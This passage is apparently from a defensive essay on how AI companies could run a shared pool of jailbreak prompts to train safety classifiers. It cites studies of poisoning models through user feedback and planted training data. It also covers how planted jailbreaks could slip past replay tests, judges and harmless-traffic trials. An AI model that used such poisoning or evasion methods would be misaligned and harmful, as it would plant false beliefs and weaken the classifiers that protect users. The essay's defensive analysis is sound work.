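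Some developers also adjust their models according to users' upvotes and downvotes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a user could exploit this by getting a model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then upvoting the false one. Their strongest result came when the attacker could write training examples directly, which an ordinary user can't do. After training with 200 such examples out of 2,000, a small model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. Its general-knowledge test score barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage. The team found that ordinary users could also implant false claims with a few hundred interactions.

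A system that tolerates honest mistakes may still be vulnerable to planted data. *PoisonBench* (2024) found that a training method meant to tolerate mislabelled feedback was more vulnerable to planted feedback. This may be because random mistakes partly cancel out, while planted examples all push the model in the same direction. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that planted feedback had less effect when developers used separate data to train the chat model and the model that scores its answers. A jailbreak pool could likewise reserve some entries only for testing classifiers.

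### Replaying a jailbreak before accepting it

When a contributor submits a jailbreak, the pool's operators can test it by replaying the prompt on the model it reportedly works on and checking whether the model does something it would otherwise refuse. Spam networks had no equivalent test, because whether a newsletter is spam depends on what each recipient asked for.

They should also make the same request without the jailbreak. If the model answers the plain request too, the jailbreak hasn't bypassed any safeguard. Bin Safi used only requests that the model refused when asked directly, and StrongREJECT used questions that the leading models refused.

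One attempt isn't enough to test a prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a real jailbreak works one time in ten, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time. The operators might make 44 attempts instead, for a 99% chance of at least one success. But if their judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, a prompt that never works has a 59% chance of being flagged at least once in 44 attempts. Requiring three flags would reduce that chance to about 6%, and the pool would still accept about 90% of jailbreaks that work one time in ten. These two figures assume that the attempts are independent and the judge catches every success. A person can then read the flagged answers.

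Replaying the prompt on several models also shows which members need to act first. However, replay conflicts with the advice to fix a model before sharing a jailbreak, because the prompt will then fail on the contributor's current version. The contributor would have to keep the old version available for testing or provide a record that other members would trust.

Contributors shouldn't be able to test their entries on the judge that decides whether to accept them. Chao and colleagues bar people who submit attacks to JailbreakBench from using its judge, and may check submissions by hand. This matters because superficial features of an answer can change a judge's verdict, as they did for all the judges in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025). The judges that agreed more often with people were not necessarily harder to influence.

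### Why a working jailbreak can still be dangerous to use

Replaying a prompt can show that it works as a jailbreak, but not what a classifier will learn from it. Huang and colleagues designed their planted prompts to still work as jailbreaks so they would pass this test. An entry submitted in good faith can also cause false positives if it shares wording with a popular harmless template.

Members therefore need to test each new rule or classifier on harmless traffic before they let it block anything, but the total number of blocked prompts may not reveal a narrow attack. Suppose a company tries an updated classifier on 100,000 harmless prompts, and the old version blocked about 50 of them. If the attacker targeted a subject that accounts for one prompt in 10,000, the trial will include about ten prompts on that subject. Blocking all ten raises the total to about 60, which is hard to distinguish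 from ordinary variation between samples.

A more useful check is to run both versions on the same prompts and read the ones that only the new version blocks. Ten newly blocked questions about contract law would be easy to spot, but only if the sample included such questions. In Huang and colleagues' test, the classifier that blocked every programming task blocked no general conversations, so a trial on general conversations alone would not have revealed the problem.

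Testing a classifier on harmless traffic also can't reveal whether it has learned to let certain jailbreaks through. To find out, a company has to test it on known jailbreaks in many settings and styles. The company can't try every theme an attacker might have chosen, so it still needs other defences, such as checking the model's answers.

### Withdrawing an entry

In a spam network, a fingerprint stops blocking mail once the operators delete it, but deleting a jailbreak from a pool doesn't remove what a classifier has already learned from it. Each company would have to retrain its classifier without the entry or return to an earlier version, so it needs a record of which entries it used to train each version, including any variants it wrote from them.

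Automatic expiry is also less useful than it was in DCC. A jailbreak that no longer works on any member's newest model may still work on an older one that customers use. A company may also want to keep it to check that a later update doesn't bring the weakness back. The pool could instead retest old entries periodically and mark the ones that have stopped working.

### Scoring a dozen contributors

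If members record the source of each entry, as Microsoft came to require for malware samples, they can review everything else from that source when they find a planted prompt. Recording only the contributor's name offers less protection, since an honest member can pass on a planted prompt. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends that developers prefer trusted sources for pretraining data.

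A pool could also score its members by how often the others agree with their entries. Zheleva and colleagues' system for spam drew on thousands of trusted reporters, but a pool with about a dozen members has very little evidence about each. Suppose the others reject 10% of an honest company's entries because its model is unusual. Out of 20 entries, they will reject two on average, but three or more about a third of the time. A company that plants one bad entry among 20 can easily end up with the same record as an honest one.

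The members' verdicts may not be independent either. If eight of the 12 use the same judge, one mistake by that judge can look like a large majority. Members might also accept a respected rival's verdict without checking it, as some antivirus companies apparently did with Kaspersky's false detections. Because members compete, one can gain by rejecting a rival's entries or judging a partner's leniently.

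A planted entry that still works as a jailbreak could even raise its contributor's score, because the other members would replay it successfully.
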